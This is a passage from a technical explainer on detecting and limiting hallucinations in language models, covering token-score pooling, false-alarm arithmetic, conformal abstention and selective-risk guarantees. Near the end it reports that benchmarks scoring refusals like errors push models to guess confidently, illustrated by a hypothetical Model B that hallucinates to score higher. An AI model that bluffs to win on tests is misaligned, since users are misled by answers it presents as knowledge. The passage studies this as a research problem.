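| 20 entities, 1 wrong | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 40 entities, 1 wrong | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 20 entities, 3 wrong | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 20 entities, 10 wrong | 0.97 | above 0.99 |

The maximum entity score becomes a less reliable sign of an error as answers get longer, because a long answer has more chances to contain a high score by accident. Among 20 correct entities, the highest score is typically 1.8 standard deviations above the average for correct entities, which is also where a typical wrong entity scores. The mean also becomes less reliable, because one wrong entity among 20 raises it by only a twentieth of the usual gap between wrong and correct entities. The mean works better than the maximum only when a large share of the answer is wrong.

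A trained combiner can do better than averaging. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) describes a detector in which a small network converts each token's hidden state into a set of features. The detector keeps each feature's highest value anywhere in the answer, so the evidence can come from several tokens, and a final layer turns those values into one score. On LongFact answers by Mistral-Nemo, this method beat averaging by 8.1 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) with a limit of 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points with a limit of 1,024. It learns from one label per answer, so individual entities don't have to be marked. For LongFact, though, GPT-5 mini produced those labels from its own knowledge, without a search.

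Taking the maximum over tokens can also be too sensitive, particularly with token probabilities, because one unusual word may be a harmless choice of wording. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores an answer by its least confident pair of neighbouring words. It uses the arithmetic mean of the two confidences, so a pair scores very low only if both words are improbable. With a geometric mean, one improbable word is enough. For confidences of 0.9 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.46 and the geometric mean is 0.09. Switching to the geometric mean cut the AUROC on RAGTruth by about 20 points.

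Min and colleagues compared rules for combining token scores on a different task. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten new solutions to each mathematics problem it had first got wrong, and they used their detector, TokenHD, to pick the solution with the lowest combined error score.

| Rule for picking one of ten solutions | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Most common final answer (no detector) | 25.8% |
| Mean score of all tokens | 31.8% |
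| Mean score of the worst 10% of tokens | 34.3% |
| Lowest score of any token | 35.2% |
| Perfect choice | 56.4% |

Oddly, the best rule uses only the token least likely to be wrong. But the percentages fit a test of about 236 problems, in which case only two problems separate the top two rules and eight separate the lowest score from the mean, so the results are weak evidence for any of the three.

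### False alarms in long answers

Suppose the operator keeps a threshold chosen for single entities and refuses every answer that contains at least one flag. If false flags occur independently, a correct answer with n entities gets at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the false positive rate per entity.

| Entities in a correct answer | At least one false flag, f = 10% | At least one false flag, f = 1% | f needed to keep this to 5% of answers |
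|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 0.26% |
| 40 | 99% | 33% | 0.13% |

At the rates of Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe (t = 72%, f = 10%), the system would refuse 96% of 20-entity answers that contain one error, but also 88% of those that contain none. Many of the refusals of answers with an error would happen only because the probe flagged a correct entity.

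Lowering the false positive rate to 0.26% per entity would limit false refusals to 5% of correct 20-entity answers. At that rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch 16% of wrong entities, and the system would refuse about 20% of 20-entity answers with one error. These two estimates assume the normal model, which is only a rough guide at such a low false positive rate.

A live system may do worse than this calculation, because the rates that Obeso and colleagues report count only labelled entities. A system that reacts to any high-scoring token can also stop on an ordinary word between two entities.

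An operator can keep false positives from multiplying across tokens by setting the threshold on complete answers. The operator records the highest score in each of many correct answers and picks a threshold that only 5% of those scores exceed. The false positive rate is then 5% per answer, though recall still drops. Long correct answers will also exceed a shared threshold more often than short ones, so a product that generates both may need a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

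Long answers are harder to judge as a whole because they contain more tokens that could raise a false alarm, though the individual tokens are not necessarily harder to judge. The larger version of TokenHD had an F1 score of 61.0 out of 100 on solutions of under 500 tokens, 63.9 on those of 500 to 1,000 tokens, and 63.7 on those of over 1,000.

### When false flags cluster

False flags are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one detail about an obscure subject may wrongly flag the next for the same reason. Suppose 20% of correct answers concern obscure subjects, where the detector flags 42% of entities, and the other 80% concern familiar subjects, where it flags 2%. The overall false positive rate is still 10% per entity. But only 35% of correct answers with ten entities get a false flag, compared with 65% if false flags were independent.

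The remaining false refusals are very unevenly spread. The system refuses 18% of correct answers about familiar subjects and more than 99% of correct answers about obscure ones. Users who ask about obscure subjects would hardly ever get a full answer, even if the average refusal rate looked acceptable.

A per-token rate is even less informative about whole answers. TokenHD flagged about 1.3% of the tokens in correct Math-500 solutions. If these false flags occurred independently, 98% of correct 300-token solutions would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in a few solutions and covered every token in them, only 1.3% of solutions would be affected. The true figure is somewhere in between, and a team can find it only by counting how many complete answers contain a false flag.

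### Stopping at the first flag

A system can stop as soon as one token's score passes the threshold, or it can let the model finish and then judge the whole answer. If each token's score depends only on the text so far, stopping at the first flag refuses exactly the same answers as checking whether the highest score in the finished text passes the threshold. The only difference is that stopping early avoids generating the rest of the answer.

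The two approaches differ in whether the rule can use later text. A model might name *Varghese* and then add that it could not confirm the case exists. A judge of the finished answer can take that correction into account, but a system that stops at the name does so before the correction appears. Averages and the score from Fujikawa and Sato's combiner can also change as more text arrives, so a score that is high halfway through may fall by the end.

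Stopping early has another problem if the user sees the words as the model writes them, because the system can't withhold text already on the screen. It can only cross it out or add a correction. The important measure is then the delay, in tokens, between the start of a false passage and the flag.

Itkin studied this delay with a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Instead of reacting to each token separately, it adds up evidence:

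Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + log(p₁(xᵢ) / p₀(xᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the set of signals measured at token i, p₁ is how likely those signals are in a false passage, and p₀ is how likely they are in correct text. The system raises a flag when the total S reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 4 and a token's signals are 20 times likelier in false text. Starting from zero, that token raises the total to log 20 ≈ 3.0, which is too low for a flag, but a second such token raises it to 6.0 and triggers one. Correct tokens usually lower the total, but it never falls below zero, so a long stretch of correct text doesn't make the detector slower to react to a later error.

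In theory, the signals that Itkin used carry enough information to flag a false passage after about 1.3 tokens, with one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. But in practice, at the same false alarm rate on RAGTruth, a linear classifier that scored each token separately took 31 tokens. A nonlinear one took 18, and a recurrent network, which carries evidence forward from token to token, took 11 to 13. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring each token better rather than from adding up evidence across tokens.

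These delays cover only the false passages that the detectors caught, fewer than a third of the total. Including the missed passages raises the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. False passages in this dataset average about 11 tokens, so even the fastest detector tends to flag a passage as it is ending.

The allowed false alarm rate was also high. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, a correct answer of typical length (about 120 tokens) would contain more than one on average. Limiting false alarms to 1% of correct answers would require a rate of about 0.01% per token, a hundred times lower, and the detectors would presumably catch even fewer false passages at that rate.

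Badu reports a much shorter delay of 1.2 tokens for a hidden-state probe. Stopping at that point saved an average of 18.4 tokens per hallucinated answer. The two results are hard to compare, because Badu's covers only wrong entities, while Itkin's covers any passage that the source documents don't support. Badu's probe had a precision of 71.8%, so more than a quarter of the tokens it flagged were not part of a wrong entity. Badu notes that anyone using it to stop answers would also have to account for false interruptions and the extra work of restarting.

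Holding back the last 15 tokens would give a slow detector time to react. At the 24 milliseconds per token that Badu measured, this would delay the text by less than 0.4 seconds. The delay is small, but holding back tokens does not help with errors that the detector misses.

### Delivering part of an answer

A system that stops at the first flag can still give the user the text written before it. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *LEMON*. LEMON is a small network that uses the language model's token probabilities and its attention maps, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. It scores every window of eight tokens. When its confidence in the next piece of text falls below the threshold, the system withholds that piece and ends the answer.

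Partial answers need two measures of coverage. Token coverage is the average share of each answer that the user receives, while full coverage is the share of answers that arrive complete. If one answer arrives complete and another stops after 40% of its tokens, token coverage is 70% and full coverage is 50%. For partial answers, selective risk is the share of the delivered text that is hallucinated, rather than the share of delivered answers that contain an error.

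The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on RAGTruth's three tasks: summarising news, answering questions from passages, and describing a business from a database record. They trained LEMON on five models and tested it on the sixth, so it never had labels for the model it was monitoring. The area under the risk-coverage curve averaged 8.9 for LEMON and 12.3 for token probability (lower is better), and LEMON did best in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task.

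The improvement varied by model. The area fell from 7.1 to 3.4 for Llama-2-13B, but only from 14.7 to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. People had labelled the errors of the three older models, but another language model labelled those of the three newer ones, and an audit found that this model often marked supported statements as hallucinations. Worse labels may therefore partly explain the smaller gains on the newer models.

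When Llama-2-13B answered questions from passages, delivering 90% of the tokens reduced the hallucination rate by more than 43% and left 73% of the answers complete. The other 27% must have lost about 37% of their text on average, since 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.63 ≈ 0.90. This was LEMON's most favourable setting, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with an average of 0.69.

Token coverage counts 63% of an answer as 63% of its value. That may be reasonable for a list of facts, but not for an argument that stops before its conclusion or instructions that stop before the last step.

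### Removing a claim, cutting the rest or refusing

After a flag, the system can remove only the flagged claim, cut that claim and everything after it, or withhold the whole answer. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and errors and flags occur independently across claims. A detector with a per-claim AUROC of 0.90 catches about 70% of the wrong claims at a false positive rate of 10%, or about 30% at a false positive rate of 1%.

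| | 10% false positive rate | 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims delivered if the system removes flagged claims | 87% | 98% |
| Claims delivered if it cuts everything from the first flag | 31% | 78% |
| Claims delivered if it refuses any answer with a flag | 6% | 61% |
| Error rate among delivered claims, in all three cases | 1.7% | 3.6% |

If errors are independent, all three responses leave the same error rate, because an unflagged claim is just as reliable next to a flagged claim as anywhere else. Cutting more text then removes correct claims without making the remaining ones more accurate. It can help only if an error in one place makes errors elsewhere more likely.

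Itkin's data suggest this effect is mostly short-range, at least when a model answers from documents. A token had a 90.7% chance of being false if the one before it was false, and about 0.4% if the one before it was correct. Taking up to three more tokens into account barely improved the predictions. The text after a false passage was therefore nearly as reliable as the text before it, which favours removing only that passage.

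Cutting everything is easier to justify when later sentences build on the error. After inventing *Varghese*, a model may then describe what the judges decided, and that description is worthless even if none of its tokens raises a flag. Itkin cites an experiment in which planting a false statement corrupted the continuation far more often than repairing one restored it. In such cases, the system should remove the claim and everything that depends on it, or return to the point before the error and have the model continue from there.

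Removing a claim also takes more than deleting the flagged tokens. Deleting only the case name from the legal draft would leave a sentence that ends "as in". The system has to find the whole claim and repair the text around it, usually with another call to a language model. Removal can also create an error, for example if the deleted claim was the exception to a rule. Conformal methods can limit how often false claims remain after removal, but they don't check whether the remaining text still makes sense.

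The system could instead mark the suspect passage and ask the model to correct it. Min and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong, and gave it up to three attempts. When they told the model only that its solution was wrong, it corrected 16.9% of the solutions. It corrected 19.9% with TokenHD's marks in the text and 20.3% with the true errors marked. A more accurate detector would therefore have made almost no difference, because the model failed to fix most of its mistakes even when their exact locations were marked.

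## How is the threshold set, and what does a conformal guarantee promise?

Whether a detector scores tokens, claims or whole answers, the operator has to choose a threshold. Most operators start with a labelled sample of the product's answers and a target, such as a selective risk (the error rate among the answers the system gives) of at most 5%. The plain method is to sort the sample by error score, try every threshold, and keep the one that lets the system answer the most questions while the error rate measured on the sample meets the target.

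On new questions, a threshold chosen this way will often miss the target. Suppose a threshold lets through 100 of the labelled answers and its true selective risk is 8%. In 18% of samples, chance alone will leave five or fewer wrong answers among those 100, and the threshold will pass. If the operator tried ten such thresholds, each on its own 100 answers, at least one would pass 86% of the time. Thresholds on a single detector share most of their answers, so the real figure is between 18% and 86%. The search favours thresholds that had few errors in the sample by chance, so the chosen threshold's error rate tends to be higher on new questions.

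In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues give the same warning about software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. To avoid the problem, they use a procedure that Geifman and El-Yaniv designed for image classifiers.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv add a safety margin. If a threshold lets through m labelled answers and k of them are wrong, their upper bound b on the true selective risk is the solution of

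Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

The left side is the probability of finding k or fewer errors if the true rate were b. With δ = 0.05, a true rate above b would produce so few errors in less than 5% of samples. The operator accepts the threshold only if b is below the target. For a target of 5% and a single threshold fixed in advance, the formula gives these limits:

| Labelled answers let through | Most errors allowed among them | Measured error rate |
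|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 208 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 2,000 | 83 | 4.2% |

With few labeled examples, the measured error rate has to be far below the target, so the system refuses many questions it could safely have answered.

The full procedure, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), also searches for the threshold. It tests one in the middle of the sorted sample, then a looser one if the bound meets the target or a stricter one if it doesn't, and repeats. A sample of 5,000 takes 13 steps, and each step uses δ/13 instead of δ to allow for the repeated attempts. On CIFAR-10, with an error target of 1% and a classifier that was right on 93.5% of images, the system answered for 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. It also met the other five targets, from 2% to 6%.

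The stated confidence of 99.9% is harder to accept than these test results. At the 1% target, the model was wrong on about 31 of the 3,900 images let through during calibration. The formula gives a bound of about 1.3% for those counts, even before any allowance for the search, but the published bound is 0.99%. The search also chooses each threshold based on the previous test's result, while the proof assumes the thresholds are fixed.

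*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two stricter ways to account for searching over thresholds. The operator can list K thresholds beforehand and test each at δ/K, a Bonferroni correction. With 50 thresholds and δ = 0.05, an error-free sample would need 135 answers instead of 59. Alternatively, the operator can pick a threshold on one labelled set and test only that threshold on a second set, which needs no correction but requires splitting the labels.

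### Conformal abstention, step by step

Conformal methods assume that the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If so, the new question is as likely as any labelled one to be the hardest of the group, the second hardest, and so on. Because this argument uses only ranks, it doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

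*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) applies this to a system that either answers or says "I don't know". The system samples several answers to the same question and uses the language model to check which of them match. The number of matches is the score, and a low score suggests an error.

Next, the operator takes n labelled questions and tries different thresholds. The loss on a question is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. If L is the average loss at some threshold and α is the limit, the operator chooses the loosest threshold for which

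n/(n + 1) × L + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term assumes the worst case, that the system will answer the new question wrongly. Since the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss can't exceed the average over all of them, and the formula keeps that average at or below α. This is an example of conformal risk control, which limits the expected value of a loss. The standard proof requires that the loss never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. That holds here because abstaining on more questions can't add wrong answers.

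Suppose the operator has 99 labelled questions and the limit is 5%. The formula then reduces to (wrong answers + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.05, which allows at most four wrong answers.

| Matches required to answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Left side of the formula | Error rate among given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 25 | 26% | 25% |
| 4 | 80 | 14 | 15% | 18% |
| 6 | 66 | 8 | 9% | 12% |
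| 8 | 50 | 4 | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 33 | 2 | 3% | 6% |

The operator chooses eight matches, and the system refuses about half of all questions.

The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can lead to a threshold whose true rate of wrong answers is above 5%. With 99 questions and finely graded scores, about one sample in twenty would push that rate above 9%. With 999 questions, about one in twenty would push it above 6.2%. SGR instead limits the share of unlucky samples to δ.

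In tests on question-answering datasets, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues found that their method reliably kept the rate of wrong answers within the limit. On Temporal Sequences, a dataset with long responses, it abstained much less often than methods based on token probabilities. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, it did about as well as they did.

### Errors per question and errors per answer

In the example, the system gave 50 answers and four of them were wrong, an error rate of 8% under a limit of 5%. The formula isn't at fault. It limits the undetected-error rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, and refused questions count as harmless. The selective risk that such a limit allows is

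α / coverage

If wrong answers are limited to 5% of all questions and the system refuses half of them, up to 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong, or up to 25% if it refuses 80%. A user who hears that a system "hallucinates at most 5% of the time" will probably assume this means the answers they receive, so an operator who advertises a conformal guarantee should specify which rate it limits.

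An operator can't limit the selective risk by simply putting it into the formula, because selective risk can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. If the system in the example refused one more question that it would have answered correctly, its selective risk would rise from 4/50 (8.0%) to 4/49 (8.2%). *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that, for this reason, the standard theorem of conformal risk control doesn't directly apply.

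### Limits on selective risk

One solution is to use confidence bounds like those of Geifman and El-Yaniv. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compares two of them. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the exact binomial bound given above. The simpler Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) to the measured error rate, where m is again the number of answers let through. For five errors in 208 answers, with δ = 0.05, the exact bound is 5.0% and the Hoeffding bound is 10.9%.

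Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with semantic entropy as the error score, repeating the calibration on 100 random splits of the data. These are some of their results on TriviaQA with the exact bound. A calibration fails if no threshold passes, and coverage is averaged over the successful calibrations.

| Model | Error rate without abstention | Coverage, 10% limit | Coverage, 5% limit | Failed calibrations, 5% limit |
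|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 94% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 83% | 39% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 52% | 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 57% | 30% | 99 |

Every model loses a large share of its answers when the limit drops from 10% to 5%. With the Hoeffding bound, all 100 calibrations failed at the 5% limit for six of the seven models. A failed calibration is useful because the operator learns from it that this combination of model, detector and sample can't support the target.

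When calibration rarely succeeds, the thresholds that pass need more caution. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna-13B passed at the 5% limit in only 14 of 100 splits, and in those its error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%. Dong and Shinnou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, calibration either fails or yields a threshold that meets the limit. Failures satisfy this guarantee, so when few thresholds pass, most of them can still exceed the limit. An operator who draws new samples until one passes repeats the mistake of the plain method.

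Their theorem also requires testing each of K thresholds at δ/K, but they used δ throughout the experiments. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, in which the operator tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm continues after a failure, scanning the whole sample and keeping the loosest threshold that passes, so this justification doesn't apply. Most of the measured error rates stayed below the limit anyway, so the practical harm may be small.

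Another approach, linear expectation constraints (LEC), gets rid of the ratio. Let A be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and let E be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Then the selective risk is at most α exactly when the average of

A × (E − α)

is at most zero. With α = 0.05, each wrong answer adds 0.95 and each correct answer subtracts 0.05, so the system needs 19 correct answers to make up for one wrong one.

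This average can still rise or fall as the threshold changes. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a correction for the instability of the chosen threshold. It proves a finite-sample bound on selective risk, provided a stricter threshold already known to be safe leaves enough margin. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* offers a lighter method, but its bound is exact only as the calibration sample grows very large. For a team with a few hundred labels, choosing a threshold on one set and testing it on another with the exact bound is probably the easiest option to get right.

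### Conformal factuality

A long answer may be mostly correct, so withholding all of it over one false claim is wasteful. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead remove the least certain claims until the remaining text is probably free of errors, a method they call conformal factuality.

GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. The system then samples five more answers and counts how many of them contain each claim. Suppose a biography has five claims, with counts of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim with a count of 3 is false. To remove the false claim, the filter has to require a count of at least 4, which also removes the true claim with a count of 1.

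The operator works out this minimum safe requirement for each of n labelled answers and sorts the results from lowest to highest. For a target of 1 − α, the filter uses the requirement in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine labelled biographies and a target of 80%, that is the eighth. A new biography's requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the ten possible positions relative to those nine, so it is no higher than the eighth in at least 80% of cases.

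The guarantee applies to whole answers. In at least 80% of them, every remaining claim should be true. An answer that keeps one false claim fails, even if its other 20 claims are true.

Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. About a quarter to a third of the original biographies contained no false claim. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions people typed into Google, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only a tenth of the steps. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed an exact birth date and three supposed award nominations but kept the account of his career.

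To test the guarantee, they split each set of 50 in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The results matched the target closely on average but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Part of that spread comes from having only 25 answers to test on. Even so, 25 labelled answers are too few for an operator to rely on the resulting threshold, although the theorem holds with that many.

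### Averages that hide weak subjects

Abstention and claim removal, as described so far, come with marginal guarantees, which hold on average over all questions. Suppose 90% of questions are about well-known people, and 6% of the filtered answers to them contain a false claim. The other 10% are about obscure people, and 46% of the filtered answers to those contain one. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 46% = 10%, so the system meets a target of 90% of answers without false claims, even though nearly half its answers about obscure people contain one.

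Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this pattern in biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold, the failure rate varied with page views, and answers about rarely viewed people were the least reliable. No method can guarantee a rate for every question without strong assumptions or useless output. Cherian and colleagues therefore aim for a conditional guarantee, which holds within each group the operator defines, such as a topic or a range of page views.

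Their threshold depends on features of the question and answer. They fit it by quantile regression, which estimates, for each combination of features, the requirement that a chosen share of answers would satisfy. On the biographies, the method kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones, so answers about obscure people were shorter, but the failure rate stayed near the target in every group.

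Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires more labelled answers. The plain rule needs at least 9 labelled answers for a target of 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%; with fewer, it removes the whole answer. An operator who treats 20 topics separately needs at least the same number for each topic, and several times more for stable results.

Cherian and colleagues also object that filters remove too much. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a filter with a 90% target deleted almost the whole answer. Their level-adaptive method set a target of 63% for this question, kept nearly everything, and reported the 63% with the answer. Across several sets of medical questions, the method aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims and mostly did, with reported probabilities between 50% and 85%. Those probabilities were well calibrated, so roughly 70% of the answers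 with a stated probability of 70% had no unsupported claims. The patient can see the probability, but the method doesn't determine whether a 63% chance of having no unsupported claims is high enough to act on.

They also trained a better error score by combining four existing ones, which let the filter keep 39% of the claims on average, up from 24%, at a fixed target of 90%. On the biographies, the available scores were so weakly related to the truth that the researchers allowed up to three false claims per answer.

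Ye, Pan and Li (2026) extend the conditional approach in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* by letting the threshold vary continuously with features of the prompt. Their system returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. They report that, with one threshold for all prompts, the set can miss the correct answer too often on hard prompts and include it more often than the target requires on easy ones. Their method guarantees only that the set is likely to contain a correct answer, so someone still has to choose from it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies the group-wise approach to systems that either answer or abstain.

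### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

Exchangeability fails as soon as users start asking different questions. In the worked example, the threshold let through 4 of 25 wrong answers. If the model began to fail twice as often and the detector caught the same share of errors, the rate of wrong answers getting through would double, and the method would not alert the operator. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes the same weakness in medicine, where a guarantee can fail at a new hospital because some diseases are more common in its region, even if the images look the same. An operator who knows the new mix in advance, for example from patient records, can reweight or resample the calibration set to match it.

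Reweighting doesn't help when the questions stay the same but the model's scores on them change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies models calibrated while answering alone and then deployed in groups, where each model reads the others' answers. The resulting social pressure changes the model's scores, and an attacker can exploit this. Similarly, *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* certifies only a complete, frozen pipeline, so any change to the pipeline requires recalibration.

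*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that claim filters in systems that answer from retrieved documents hold up poorly when the data shift or the documents contain distracting material. Cherian and colleagues' method can protect only against kinds of shift that the operator specifies beforehand.

A system can also keep adjusting its threshold after deployment. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests this with GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B on streams of 30,000 questions that switch from one dataset to another, sometimes repeatedly. "Bandit feedback" means the system learns the outcome of only the choice it made. Most products get even less feedback, since users rarely report whether an answer was correct. An operator would probably have to pay people to check a steady sample of answers.

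### What the labels measure

A conformal guarantee limits the rate of labelled errors. If the labeller overlooks one error in five, a 5% limit on selective risk allows a true error rate of about 6.3%. The gap can be much larger. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. By that measure, Qwen2.5-3B got only 16.3% of the questions wrong, surprisingly few for such a small model. The measure may well accept wrong answers that resemble the right ones, and the guarantee would then not count them as errors.

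Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their data themselves because they found extensive errors in the crowd-sourced labels of earlier work. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues also use a conformal step to set the similarity threshold that decides whether two answers match, which limits matching errors. This step still requires some initial human labels.

Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to do without labels in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*. They turn each sampled answer into a vector and measure how closely it aligns with the others. Their basic guarantee is that a new answer will fall within the usual range with a chosen probability. This doesn't limit errors, because a mistake that the model repeats in every sample counts as typical. A second step connects typicality to factual accuracy and needs reference answers, but only during calibration.

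### Guarantees met by saying nothing

An empty answer contains no false claims, so a system can satisfy most of these guarantees by refusing every question. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how far real results can shift toward empty answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, and a conformal filter removed unsupported claims. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of answers that were either empty or fully supported, which is what the guarantee covers.

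| Target | Answers that were not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers that were fully supported | Empty or fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% | 85% | 91% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 89% | 98% |

The system met every target, but only because empty answers counted as successes. Among non-empty answers, the share that were fully supported was below the target each time. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of questions that got a non-empty, fully supported answer from 62% to 19%. It also didn't make the remaining claims more reliable, since 90% of them had support at the 80% target and 87% at the 95% target.

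The trade-off remains with a newer model. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested GPT-6 Luna as well as Llama-3.1-8B in a system that decides when to search again. On three datasets, stricter targets led to better-supported answers, but also to fewer claims and more empty answers.

How much a system has to refuse depends on the detector. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong and the operator wants wrong answers on at most 5% of all questions. Under the normal model of scores, the system has to refuse 25% of questions with a detector whose AUROC is 0.90, and 52% with one whose AUROC is 0.71. With a detector that assigns scores at random, the system can meet the same limit by refusing 75%, but a fifth of the answers it gives will still be wrong.

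## What happens when a flag makes the system abstain?

Abstaining is the easiest response to build, because the system needs no documents, second model or human reviewer. Obeso and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA using LoRA probes trained with the KL penalty. The software stopped an answer and replied with something like "I don't know" whenever any token's probe score exceeded 0.5.

With the probe running, Llama-3.3-70B's attempt rate fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Multiplying the two rates shows that correct answers fell from about 21% to 10% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%.

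| Out of 1,000 questions | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| "I don't know" | 239 | 809 |

The probe removes 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Users get an answer to fewer than one question in five, and half of those answers are still wrong.

Of the 570 extra refusals, 454 prevented a wrong answer and 116 withheld a correct one, a flag precision of 80%. This is only somewhat higher than the 72% expected from random refusals, since 72% of the model's attempts were wrong. The probe left 191 answers, 96 correct and 95 wrong, whereas refusing the same number at random would have left about 53 correct and 138 wrong.

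The other four models show the same pattern.

| Model | Correct answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 | 19.7% → 48.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 | 18.6% → 37.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 | 9.1% → 23.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 | 5.5% → 11.3% |

Obeso and colleagues consider the method impractical for products whose users expect both accuracy and helpfulness, because reducing errors meaningfully also means losing about half of the correct answers. In a product where the model makes errors less often than on SimpleQA, a larger share of the refusals would withhold correct answers.

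The results in the table also depend heavily on the model's own behaviour. Without a probe, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 90% of the questions, and it gave fewer wrong answers (81 against 99) and more correct ones (20 against 13) than Qwen-2.5-7B did with a probe. So it matters why some models guess much more than others, and whether developers can change this without an outside detector.

### Why most tests reward a guess

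Adding the probe would lower Llama-3.3-70B's score on a typical leaderboard from 21.2% to 9.6%, because refusals earn no more than wrong answers there. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while a refusal earns none. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive to guess for the hallucinations that survive later training. They imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is the same except that it guesses whenever A would decline. Model B scores higher, so developers who optimise for such tests end up with something closer to Model B.

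The strength of the incentive to guess depends on the test. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) looks at four popular benchmarks, none of which gives any credit for declining to answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, such as MMLU, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score even for a model that knows nothing. On tests with open answers, such as the mathematics problems in GSM8K, a random answer is almost certainly wrong, so guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. Models can also be trained with the same scoring, since reinforcement learning on GSM8K usually gives a refusal the same zero reward as a wrong answer.

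The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* gives an example in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake costs 3 and a refusal earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

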